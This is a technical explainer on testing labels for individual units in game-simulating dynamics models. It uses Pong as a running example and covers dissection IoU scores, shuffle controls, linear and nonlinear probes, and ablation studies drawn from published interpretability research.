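A classifier has one image per prediction, so the mask comes from that image. A dynamics model takes in several past frames and produces a new one. For a unit in an encoder, the natural mask comes from the latest input frame. For a unit close to the output, it comes from the predicted frame. Bau and colleagues make this point about image generators, where a unit activates before the image exists and so helps to draw the object and cannot be detecting it. They compared units with objects in the generated image, then removed some of the units to check that they affected the image.

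Units in the middle of a model such as DIAMOND could match either the current frame or the next one, so it makes sense to score them against both. Suppose the 4 × 4 ball moves three pixels to the right per frame, so that its present and next positions share only a 1 × 4 strip. A unit that marks the present position perfectly scores 0.78 against the current mask and about 0.12 against the next one, if its surplus positions miss the ball's next position. The scores are reversed for a unit that marks the next position. The test is much weaker on an 8 × 8 map, because a three-pixel move often leaves the ball in the same cell.

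### Units that respond to a place on the screen

Many convolutional networks encode position, even though a filter should in principle respond to its pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears. *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time* (Kowal, 2025) reviews evidence that the cause is mainly zero-padding, the border of zeros that lets a filter operate at the edge of an image. Some filters learn to respond to particular rows, columns or corners next to this border. The same effect can create blind spots where a network overlooks small objects, which is a concern when the object is a ball that spends time near the walls.

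Such a unit can get a convincing but false label in a game where parts of the screen never move. Suppose the score display covers the same 20 pixels in every frame. A unit that responds to the top edge always marks 20 pixels, 16 of them on the display, and would do so even if the display were blank. Its IoU for "score display" is 16 / 24, or 0.67, far higher than unit 37's IoU for the ball.

The researcher can expose the problem by shuffling the masks, pairing each activation map with the mask from a frame in another episode and recomputing the IoU. Unit 37 marks the ball's current position, so its score falls from 0.38 to about 0.002 if the ball is equally likely to be anywhere. The edge unit still scores 0.67. The paddles give intermediate results because each stays in one column and often returns to the same height. The new masks should come from other episodes because the ball barely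 moves between neighbouring frames, so shuffling those would preserve much of the overlap.

A unit that still scores high after shuffling may be responding to the display or only to its location. These frames cannot distinguish the two, because the display always appears in the same place. The researcher would have to move or erase the display and check whether the unit's activity changes with it. But the model never saw such frames in training, so its response to them may be unusual.

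Shuffling also gives a better cut-off than 0.04. The researcher can repeat the shuffle 1,000 times, record the highest IoU among all pairs of units and concepts each time, and use the 99th percentile of those maxima as the cut-off. Fixed positions and chance alone would rarely produce a score that high. The calculation needs to exclude concepts that never move, or they will make the cut-off too high for the other concepts to reach.

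### Labels for motion

A single frame has no region that corresponds to "moving left". In a review, Kowal found no method that compares units in video-understanding models with a large set of ready-made concepts, and gives two main reasons. Outlining every concept in every frame of a video takes too much labour, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts such a model might represent, including motion, flicker and combinations of motion with objects. (The review leaves out generative models, so it does not cover Liu's thesis.) A game simulator removes most of the outlining work, but it does not provide a complete list of concepts.

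One solution is to make the mask depend on the motion. The mask for "ball moving left" is the ordinary ball mask in frames where the ball moves left, and is empty in the rest. If the ball moves left in 500 of the 1,000 frames, this mask covers 8,000 positions. Suppose unit 37 responds equally to both directions, so that 5,000 of the 10,000 positions it shares with the ball mask fall in those 500 frames. Its IoU for "ball moving left" is then 5,000 / 23,480, or 0.21, and its score for "ball moving right" is the same. Both scores are well above the 0.04 cut-off, even though the unit has no preference for either direction. Comparing them with its higher score for plain "ball", 0.38, correctly suggests that the unit responds to the ball whichever way it moves.

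Suppose a unit marks the whole ball when it moves left and never marks it when it moves right. It scores 0.39 for "ball moving left", 0.28 for "ball" and 0 for "ball moving right". A motion label needs all three scores. Otherwise, a unit that detects the ball in any state could be mistaken for a motion detector.

A tuning curve, which neuroscientists use to describe cells in the visual system, shows how a unit's response changes with direction. The researcher groups frames by the direction $\theta$ in which the ball is moving and computes $R(\theta)$, the unit's average activation at the ball's location in each group. A common summary compares the preferred direction with its opposite:

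$$D = \frac{R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{opposite}}}{R_{\text{preferred}} + R_{\text{opposite}}}$$

For activations that are never negative, $D$ runs from 0 for no preference to 1 for a response to one direction only. Average activations of 3 for leftward motion and 1 for rightward motion give 0.5. The curve uses activations directly, so it needs no threshold and can reveal a moderate preference that a mask would hide. It can also mislead if direction and position are correlated. If most leftward shots in the test frames cross the top of the court, a unit that responds to the top of the court will appear to prefer leftward motion. Comparing frames in which the ball is in the same place but heading in different directions avoids this problem.

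Kowal's own method tests more broadly whether a unit carries information about motion or about appearance. It uses two kinds of video pair. The first is one clip redrawn in two artistic styles, so that only the appearance differs. The second is two copies of a redrawn clip with their frames shuffled, so that only the motion differs. If a unit's activations share much more information across the first kind of pair than across the second, it is mainly a motion unit. The method does not need a list of concepts, but without one it cannot identify which motion the unit responds to. In Pong, the researcher could make the first kind of pair by recolouring the ball and paddles.

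### Units without a map

Each unit in GameGAN's LSTM or DreamerV3's recurrent state produces a single number per frame, so it has no active region to overlap with the ball. Liu addressed this problem in theory. The practical solution is to compute IoU over frames instead of pixels. The IoU is then the number of frames where the unit is active and the concept is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

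The original cut-offs don't work here. With a threshold at the top 0.5%, a unit is active in only five of 1,000 frames. If the score is 5 in 200 of the 1,000 frames, no unit can have an IoU above 5 / 200, or 0.025, for "the score is 5". A sensible alternative is to set the threshold so that the unit is active in as many frames as the concept is true.

The concept must also vary between frames. "Ball" is true in every frame of the example, so it cannot distinguish one unit from another, but "ball in the left half" and the ball's row can. Correlation can score units against a numerical concept like the row, but it only detects activations that steadily rise or fall with the row. A unit that is most active when the ball is in the middle row, and equally inactive at the top and bottom, would have a correlation near zero. The researcher can detect such units by dividing the court into bands and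 treating each band as its own concept.

Labels from whole frames are weaker evidence than labels from maps. When the left paddle follows the ball, "ball near the top" and "left paddle near the top" are true in many of the same frames, and the activation has no location to show which object the unit responds to. This is another reason to include weak players, whose paddles are often in the wrong place. The unit and the concept also both change slowly, so they can line up by accident. The episode shuffle shows how often that happens by pairing the unit's activations from one episode with the concept's values from another.

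### Later work on labels and scores

One objection to dissection is that a unit may respond to more than one thing. Compositional labels address this by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose 8,000 of unit 37's remaining active positions fall on score digits, which cover 10,000 positions in all. Its IoU is 0.38 for "ball", 0.36 for "digit" and 0.63 for "ball OR digit". The label "ball" alone leaves out 39% of the unit's active positions. But the number of candidate labels grows quickly. Ten concepts yield 45 OR pairs and 45 AND pairs, and a longer search is more likely to find a good match by chance, so the final score should come from episodes not used in the search.

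A second objection to dissection is that it can only find concepts on its list. Kowal describes two systems that loosen this limit by connecting vision with language. For MILAN, researchers collected about 60,000 human descriptions of the regions that most activated units in seven networks, and trained a captioning model on them. The model generates a phrase for a new unit from its most active regions. LaViSE learns to match a network's activations to the text of object labels and can produce words absent from its training labels. In a game, a system like these might suggest a concept the researcher had not thought of, such as "corner of the court". But MILAN learned from photographs, so its captions for blocky 64 × 64 frames would need careful checking.

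Captions based only on the most active regions can also be too general. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether various scores can detect labels that are too general or too specific. In their Missing Labels Test, they randomly deleted half of a correct concept's labels. In the Extra Labels Test, they randomly added false labels until the concept had twice as many labels. A sound score should fall in both tests. The table shows the results of applying both tests to unit 37's 10,000 shared positions.

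| Score for "ball" | Correct labels | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the unit's active positions that are on the ball | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Share of the ball's positions where the unit is active | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Share of all positions where unit and label agree | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| IoU | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The false labels do not affect the first score, and the missing ones do not affect the second. The third is always close to 1 because most of the frame lies outside both the unit's active region and the ball. A unit whose active region never overlapped the ball would still score 0.991.

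Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units in vision and language models and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001. IoU fell for 93.6% of units when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra labels. Correlation fell for 99.4% and 99.9%. The share of active positions that show the concept never fell in the Extra Labels Test. The failures were mostly due to rare concepts. Nearly every score passed the Extra Labels Test when the concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, but many failed as it became rarer. The ball in the Pong example is rare, covering 0.4% of positions.

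These results answer the objection that IoU is the wrong kind of measure, but they do not justify the 0.04 cut-off or the 0.5% threshold, and a further experiment suggests that the threshold is a weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose function was known, such as those in the final layer of a classifier, and checked whether each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88 and IoU 0.81. They suggest that IoU probably scored lower because a threshold discards information and no single setting suits every unit.

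Correlation also removes the limit on rare objects. A unit that outputs 1 on the bonus item and 0 everywhere else has a correlation of 1 with the item's mask, even if the item appears in only 50 frames. Coarse maps are still a problem. If a perfect unit on an 8 × 8 map activates a block of 64 pixels around a 16-pixel ball, its correlation with the full-size mask is only about 0.5, so the researcher still has to shrink the mask first. For unit 37, the correlation is worth reporting alongside the IoU, with shuffled values for both.

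Neither number helps answer the objection that a well-labelled unit may play no part in the model's predictions. Oikarinen and colleagues test only labels that describe which inputs activate a unit, and compositional and written labels also describe when the unit is active.

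## Checking the label with probes

Unlike dissection, a probe needs no activation threshold and works on units that have no map.

### Ridge regression and R²

The usual probe is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For frame $i$, let $a_i$ be the list of activations and $y_i$ the row of the ball. The probe predicts $\hat{y}_i = w \cdot a_i + b$, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

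$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot a_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A layer can have thousands of activations, many of them correlated, and without the penalty the probe would fit noise. The researcher picks $\lambda$ on the tuning episodes and computes the score on the test episodes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average row. Errors can be large even when $R^2$ is high. If the ball's row has a standard deviation of 16 pixels, an $R^2$ of 0.81 means a typical error of 7 pixels, nearly twice the height of a 4 × 4 ball, so reporting the error in pixels as well is useful.

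For a convolutional unit, the probe should receive the map and not just its average, because a single average discards the location. Averaging unit 37's 64 × 64 map over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels gives 64 numbers. The probe can then recover the ball's row by giving each block a weight that depends on its vertical position. If the unit shows only which block the ball is in, $R^2$ can reach at most about 0.98.

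### Three probes for each labelled unit

For each unit that dissection has labelled, the researcher trains three probes for the same concept:

1. one on the whole layer
2. one on the unit alone
3. one on the layer without the unit

The third probe has to be trained from scratch. Deleting unit 37 from a finished probe shows only how much that probe relied on it, whereas a new probe can use other units that carry the same information. The first probe's weights can't replace this test either, because ridge regression splits the weight between units that duplicate each other.

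The table shows how to interpret some invented $R^2$ scores for the ball's row.

| Whole layer | Unit 37 alone | Layer without unit 37 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | Unit 37 carries most of the information |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Unit 37 carries it, but so do other units |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.94 | Other units carry it, singly or as a distributed code |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.60 | Unit 37 helps only in combination with other units |
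| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | A linear probe cannot read it from this layer |

The third row would be surprising for a unit with a high IoU, since a unit that marks the ball in most frames should show where the ball is. This could happen because dissection uses only the top 0.5% of activations, and weaker activity elsewhere on the map may obscure the ball's position.

The researcher can find out whether the code is distributed by running the single-unit probe on every unit in the layer. Suppose that 16 units each output the ball's row plus independent noise with four times the row's variance. A probe on $n$ of these units has an $R^2$ of $n/(n+4)$, so one unit scores 0.20, all 16 score 0.80, and removing any one of the 16 lowers the score only to 0.79. If a single other unit carried the information, that unit would score well by itself.

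The fourth row can mislead, because a unit can add information about the ball without responding to it. Suppose unit 12 outputs the sum of the ball's row and the paddle's row, unit 37 outputs only the paddle's row, and the two positions are independent and equally variable. For predicting the ball's row, unit 12 alone has an $R^2$ of 0.5 and unit 37 alone has 0, but together they have 1, because subtracting unit 37's output from unit 12's leaves the ball's row. Unit 37 therefore adds 0.5 to the score even though it detects only the paddle.

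A probe that reads only unit 37 can score well on the ball's position even if the unit responds to every bright shape, because the paddles stay in their own columns and the probe can ignore them. The researcher should therefore probe unit 37 for the paddles' positions too. If the unit predicts them as well as it predicts the ball's, "ball" is too narrow a label.

A ridge probe on the whole layer makes exactly the same predictions if a researcher replaces the units with rotated mixtures, as in the control for dissection, and does not rescale the units separately. The second and third probes do depend on which units the network has. The researcher should repeat both for every unit in the layer so that each score can be compared with the others. A drop of 0.02 after removing unit 37 is notable if the median drop is 0.001, but not if it is 0.015.

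This three-probe comparison is a proposed design, and no known published results show how often each pattern occurs in a dynamics model.

### Controls for the probe

Part of a probe's score may come from the input or from the probe itself. Training the same probe on raw pixels shows how much of the information was easy to read before the network processed the frame. The pixels should cover all the frames that the model receives. Zhang found that a pixel probe for the ball's position had an $R^2$ of −1.31, far below the probes on IRIS and DIAMOND. But a ridge probe with a strong enough penalty would predict roughly the average position and score about 0. The much lower score suggests overfitting or a difference between training and test frames, so this baseline probably understates how much information about the ball's position the pixels contain.

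An untrained network with the same architecture is a harder baseline to beat than always guessing the most common value. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) trained linear classifiers to read game variables from 22 Atari games, using frames from random play. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average score was 0.14 for guessing the most common value, 0.44 for an untrained convolutional network, and 0.58 for a network trained to predict the next frame. In Pong, the two networks scored 0.17 and 0.70, so most of the trained network's score there came from training. F1 counts a position that is off by one pixel as wrong, so these scores are hard to compare with $R^2$.

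An untrained network can score higher than a trained one. Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained on the games for 50 million steps. The agents' features averaged 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames, though the researchers call this result preliminary.

Unit 37 has no counterpart in an untrained network, so the researcher should compare its score with those of all the untrained units. On a mostly black court, a random filter will respond to anything bright, and its map may reveal the ball's position quite well. If the typical untrained unit scores 0.85 on its own, a score of 0.90 for unit 37 is unimpressive.

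To test the probing procedure, the researcher shuffles the labels between episodes, as for dissection, then trains and tests the probe as usual. The $R^2$ should be close to 0 or below it, and a clearly higher score suggests a leak between the training and test data. The error with shuffled labels can also serve as a baseline. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* reports probe errors as a percentage of this baseline for DreamerV3 and two other dynamics models on three simple control tasks. In most conditions, the error was 0–7% for positions but 3–22% for velocities. A researcher checking a label such as "ball moving left" should therefore probe for velocity separately rather than rely on a good score for position.

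Shuffling the labels does not test whether a probe is too flexible, because even a very flexible probe cannot predict random labels on new episodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this problem for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed on new sentences by memorising words. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the MLP could memorise much more. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy to 80.6% and its real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points.

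Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity", which is unrelated to a unit's selectivity for balls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents it as the way to judge a probe, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may look little like real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored as the least selective on control tasks, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. This may be because the representation itself helps with the random labels, in which case the control accuracy reflects more than the probe's capacity.

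*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) proposes a different baseline for variables that never appear directly in the training data. The researcher also probes for the values the variable would take under different rules. If these alternative values are at least as easy to read, in a formally defined sense, but the probe scores lower on them, then part of the score on the real values must come from what the network learned in training. In a game where the ball passes behind an obstacle, the alternative could be the hidden ball's position under a different bounce rule. The method is less useful for a ball that is always visible.

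### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, while an MLP can also compute nonlinear functions of them. If the MLP scores much higher, the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot fully extract. Suppose a unit outputs the cube of the ball's signed distance from the middle row (negative below the middle), and the ball is equally likely to be in any row. When predicting the signed distance from this unit, a linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0.84 and a good nonlinear probe has an $R^2$ of 1.

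Using only a linear probe can lead to the opposite conclusion from the one an MLP probe would support. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) tests an extra training target for a dynamics model. In Two-Room, a simulated navigation task, linear probes performed worse with the target, but MLP probes performed better. The paper concludes that the model encoded position better but in a more entangled form.

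The gap has two other possible causes. An MLP may compute the ball's position by itself, so it needs its own pixel and untrained-network controls. If an MLP scores 0.95 on the layer and 0.94 on the pixels, there is little evidence that the network computed the position. The gap can also come from poor training, because ridge regression has an exact solution, whereas an MLP's training may end before it reaches its best fit. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), MLPs trained for 30 epochs generally scored below ridge probes on the same representation, even though an MLP can approximate any linear function. The paper therefore compares models only on scores from the same type of probe. A researcher who wants to interpret the gap should first train the MLP until its score on the tuning episodes stops rising.

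### When the paddle gives away the ball

A skilled player's paddle follows the ball, so its position alone can predict the ball's. If the two positions have a correlation of 0.9, the prediction has

$$R^2 = 0.9^2 = 0.81$$

A layer that represents the paddle and not the ball could therefore be mistaken for one that represents the ball. The pixel and untrained-network controls don't rule this out, since the paddle is larger than the ball and may be easier for every probe to decode.

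A restricted shuffle can separate the two. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where success depended partly on how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from. One of its controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position in the chain. For Pong, the researcher would shuffle the ball's positions among frames with the same paddle height, so that the shuffled positions are related to the frames only through paddle height. If the probe scores 0.81 with shuffled labels and 0.95 with real ones, the layer accounts for 0.14 of the 0.19 that the paddle leaves unexplained, or 74%.

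A more direct test uses episodes in which the paddle and ball move independently, which random actions can provide for the player's own paddle. Suppose a layer represents only the paddle. A probe trained on skilled play learns to predict the ball's position as 0.9 times the paddle's, with both measured in standard deviations from their averages. On the independent episodes, its $R^2$ falls from 0.81 to −0.81. A probe that uses the layer's information about the ball would keep its score. But a probe trained on skilled play may rely on the paddle's position even if the layer also represents the ball, so the researcher should train another probe on the independent episodes. If the new probe succeeds, the layer contains the ball's position.

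Random actions don't help with the other paddle in Pong, because the game makes the opponent follow the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a random player for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The paddle's height alone would therefore predict the ball's height with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The restricted shuffle also helps little here, because the paddle leaves less than 1% of the variance in the ball's height unexplained.

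Editing the game solves this problem. Delfosse and colleagues used one version of Pong in which the opponent is invisible but still plays, and another in which it stops moving after it returns the ball. Agents trained on the ordinary game dropped to about the level of random play when the opponent was invisible. This suggests that they had been using its paddle to locate the ball, although maps of the important pixels had highlighted the ball as well. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes the same failure in game-playing agents, and the training data for a dynamics model of Pong contains the same correlation. The version with the stationary opponent is probably better for testing a probe on such a model, because every object stays visible and each frame looks fairly ordinary. The test would use frames from after the opponent has stopped.

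The same correlation can mislead dissection, mainly when a unit has no map and the IoU counts frames. Suppose a unit is active whenever the paddle is in the upper half of the court, and the researcher tests the concept "ball in the upper half". If the paddle and ball positions are independent, both are in the upper half in a quarter of frames, and the IoU is 0.33. If the positions are roughly normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, both are in the upper half in about 43% of frames, and the IoU is 0.75. The opponent's paddle has a correlation of 0.996 with the ball, which gives an IoU of 0.94. A probe trained on the same episodes would appear to confirm the wrong label, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence for the label until the researcher has broken the correlation.

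### Equal probe scores, different success on PushT

Models can perform very differently even when probes read information from them equally well. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of LeWM, a dynamics model that represents each image as 192 numbers and predicts future representations instead of images. In the simulated task PushT, an agent must push a block to a target position and angle. A planner tries sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the representation of the goal.

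Five versions of the model were each trained for one epoch, and ridge probes were used to read the state of the task, the action between two steps and the action needed to approach the goal. One version had collapsed, meaning that its representation gave almost every plan the same cost. Its $R^2$ for the state was −6.14, and it succeeded in 2% of trials. The other four had nearly the same probe scores as one another.

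| Version | State $R^2$ | Action $R^2$ | Goal-action $R^2$ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 49.3% |
| Trained also to predict actions from consecutive states | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 64.0% |
| With four extra training targets | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM, with action and goal-action targets | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 92.7% |

Among these four, no probe score varied by more than 0.03, while success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to geometry, since the planner relies on distances between representations, and a probe can read a state accurately even if those distances rank plans badly. They scored 64 random plans for each of 30 pairs of start and goal, and compared the model's ranking with the results in the simulator. The average rank correlation was 0.28 for LeWM and 0.41 to 0.42 for the other three. These correlations support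 their explanation but don't fully account for the differences in success, because the version with the highest correlation, 0.42, succeeded in only 64.0% of trials.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each version was trained only once, so the results don't show how much success varies between runs. Much of the difference also comes from the short training. After ten epochs, DA-LeWM succeeded in 98.7% of trials, compared with a published 96% for LeWM.

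Other work on dynamics models also shows that high probe scores don't guarantee good planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced LeWM on TwoRoom and found that a linear probe for the agent's position scored above 0.997, although the model plans less well there than a rival model, PLDM. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* shows this more cleanly on CartPole, using the true simulator in place of a learned model. Adding noise to the simulator's transitions made planning worse, but probes of the state kept an $R^2$ of 1 because each state remained perfectly readable even when it was the wrong next state.

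None of these studies probed single units. Wang and colleagues' ridge probes use all 192 numbers in the representation, and rotating it would change neither the probes' scores nor the planner's distances. The four versions could therefore get the same probe scores even if their individual units responded to completely different things, or if some versions had no interpretable units.

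## Checking the label by switching units off and on

Dissection and probing leave the model unchanged, so a researcher has to intervene to find out whether later layers use unit 37 to draw the ball. The researcher can switch the unit off (ablation) or switch it on in a place where there is no ball (insertion).

### The procedure for one predicted frame

1. Rank the layer's units by their IoU for "ball" on the selection episodes, and take unit 37 or the top few units.
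2. On the test episodes, run the unedited model on a fixed history of frames and actions, and save the frame it predicts.
3. Run it again on the same history and actions with the chosen units set to zero or another fixed value. For insertion, set them to a high value at one empty position on the court.
4. Segment both frames and count the pixels that belong to the ball, the paddles and the score.
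5. Subtract the counts, then average within each episode and across episodes.

The edited and unedited runs need the same random numbers. DIAMOND, for instance, starts each frame from noise, so even two unedited runs may place the ball slightly differently. In DIAMOND the edit should also apply at every denoising step, or later steps may undo its effect. The count covers only the first predicted frame, because the model's own altered output also affects later frames.

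The researcher should record the ball's position as well as count its pixels, because a U-Net's shortcut connections can carry information about the ball from the input frame around the edited layer. Ablating a unit at the bottleneck could then leave a complete ball in its old position. Looking at some of the frames also helps, because a segmentation tool may mislabel images that an edit has distorted.

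### The average causal effect

*GAN Dissection* applied both edits to generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that train against a second network whose job is to spot fakes. It combines the two results in one number, the average causal effect of a set of units $U$ on a concept $c$:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after insertion, $x_a$ is the image after ablation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and positions. $s_c$ is 1 at positions where the segmentation finds the concept and 0 elsewhere. The paper also divides $s_c$ by its average in unedited images, so that rare and common objects are comparable. Ablation sets the units to zero, and insertion sets each unit to its average activation where the object appears.

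Suppose a researcher tests 100 positions on the ball and 100 on the empty court. After insertion, the segmentation finds a ball at 95 of the ball positions and 45 of the empty ones, or 70% of all 200. After ablation, it finds a ball at 30 of the 200, or 15%. The effect is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55.

If positions were drawn evenly from the whole frame, ablation would barely change the result of the same formula, because a 4 × 4 ball fills only 0.4% of a 64 × 64 frame. With the same insertion results, the effect would be 0.448 if ablation did nothing and 0.452 if it erased every ball. Reporting the two terms separately is safer.

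*GAN Dissection* also searches for the units with the largest effect. It gives each unit a strength between 0 and 1, applies partial ablations and insertions, and adjusts the strengths to increase the effect while a penalty keeps them small. The 20 units with the highest strengths form the final set. The search is a good way to find units that control an object, but not a good way to test labels, because it picks units for their effect. To test labels, the researcher should pick units by IoU alone.

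### What ablation did to generated scenes

The best-known result from this work is that ablating certain units can make a GAN's images more realistic. In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked at the ten images that most activated each of a layer's 512 units and flagged 20 units whose images had visible flaws. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. Ablating the 20 units improved the FID from 52.87 to 32.11, while ablating 20 random units gave 52.27. Human raters found the edited image more realistic than the original in 79.0% of comparisons, against 50.8% for the random units. The longer *GAN Dissection* reports a similar improvement (37% rather than 39%), with the FID falling from 43.16 to 27.14, against 43.17 for random units.

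The comparison with random units is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested on 10,000 generated images that strongly activated the flagged units. Random units were probably less active on those images, so setting them to zero was a smaller change. The researchers had also picked the 20 flagged units by looking for visible flaws, so the result supports ablation as a tool but doesn't support the labels from dissection.

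In a 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues tested labels more directly by switching off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" in a generator of church scenes. Tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images, while the buildings stayed and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The label therefore predicted the units' effect, though nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

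Some objects were much easier to remove than others. In conference rooms, ablating 20 units per object, found with the search for large effects, erased most people, curtains and windows, but only shrank tables and chairs. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. *GAN Dissection* suggests that a generator can hardly leave out objects that define a scene, such as chairs in a conference room. Redundancy could be another reason. In a living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas, so ablating 20 would leave most of them active. Both explanations are a concern for Pong, where nearly every training frame contains a ball.

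Insertion also depended on the scene. When the researchers switched on 20 door units, doors of a fitting size and style appeared on buildings, but none appeared in trees or in the sky. Later layers could evidently override the edit. A dynamics model trained only on scenes with one ball might likewise suppress a second, so a failed insertion does not refute the label. A fairer test would remove unit 37's activity at the ball's real position and add it a few pixels away, which should move the ball if the unit helps to place it.

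### The dispute over selective units

Researchers already disagreed in 2018 about whether units with clear labels matter to a network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each unit in an image classifier preferred one class. Their selectivity score has the same form as the index $D$ for direction of motion, but compares the unit's average activation for its favourite class with its average for all the others. They then ablated each unit and measured the network's loss on test images. If selective units mattered most, ablating them would raise the loss most. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the loss after ablation was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues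 concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that ablating one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy for each class. Ablating a "bed" unit in a network that recognises 365 kinds of place lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Averaging hides such losses because a drop of 23 percentage points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points if the other classes stay the same. For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

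Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes makes any ablation look somewhat specific, because one class will always do worst by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's representation and ablated random mixtures of units, again recording the worst-hit class. Ablating single units lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than ablating the mixtures did. In a further test, ablating the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, while ablating random units made a negligible difference.

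The 2020 work by Bau and colleagues supports this side of the dispute. They ranked 512 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy at recognizing ski resorts in the training images, then tested on separate images. The four most important units had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The table's first column shows accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%), and the second shows accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%).

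| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for other classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units brought accuracy down to 53.0% on average. Because the researchers picked units by their effect, this is evidence that important units tend to have sensible labels, but it doesn't show that every unit with a sensible label is important.

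Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that ablation can only test a network that has already come to rely on its units, so it cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore added a term to the training objective that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. In one network, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, and strongly encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy to about 25%. In another, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only 2%. Further checks suggested that the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations of units.

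These results are compatible because they answer different questions. Leavitt and Morcos show that an image classifier can work without highly selective units. For a researcher who wants to know whether a particular trained dynamics model uses unit 37, the class-by-class measurements of Zhou and colleagues are the better guide. The answer also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to the last convolutional layer, the damage from ablating any single unit there and the number of interpretable units both fell sharply.

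For a predicted frame, the equivalent of overall accuracy is the average squared pixel error. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, erasing a white 4 × 4 ball from a black 64 × 64 frame produces an error of only 16 / 4,096, or 0.0039. Brightening every pixel by 0.0625 produces the same error. Counting the ball pixels can distinguish a lost ball from a slightly grey court, but the average error cannot.

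### Tests from 2026

Several experiments from 2026 measure both the intended effect and a possible side effect, though none uses a convolutional dynamics model. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a network that solves number puzzles. On boards where two cells each had only one possible digit, the researchers ablated the neurons linked to one of the cells. The correct digit's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) fell by 11.4 for that cell and rose by 0.66 for the other. General damage would have lowered both logits. The same comparison can be made between the ball and the paddles in one predicted frame.

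Other effects were specific but small. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), ablating a language model's internal features that responded to a particular name caused an average drop of 0.67 logits on prompts where that name was the answer, and almost no drop on other prompts. The paper attributes the small size to redundant pathways.

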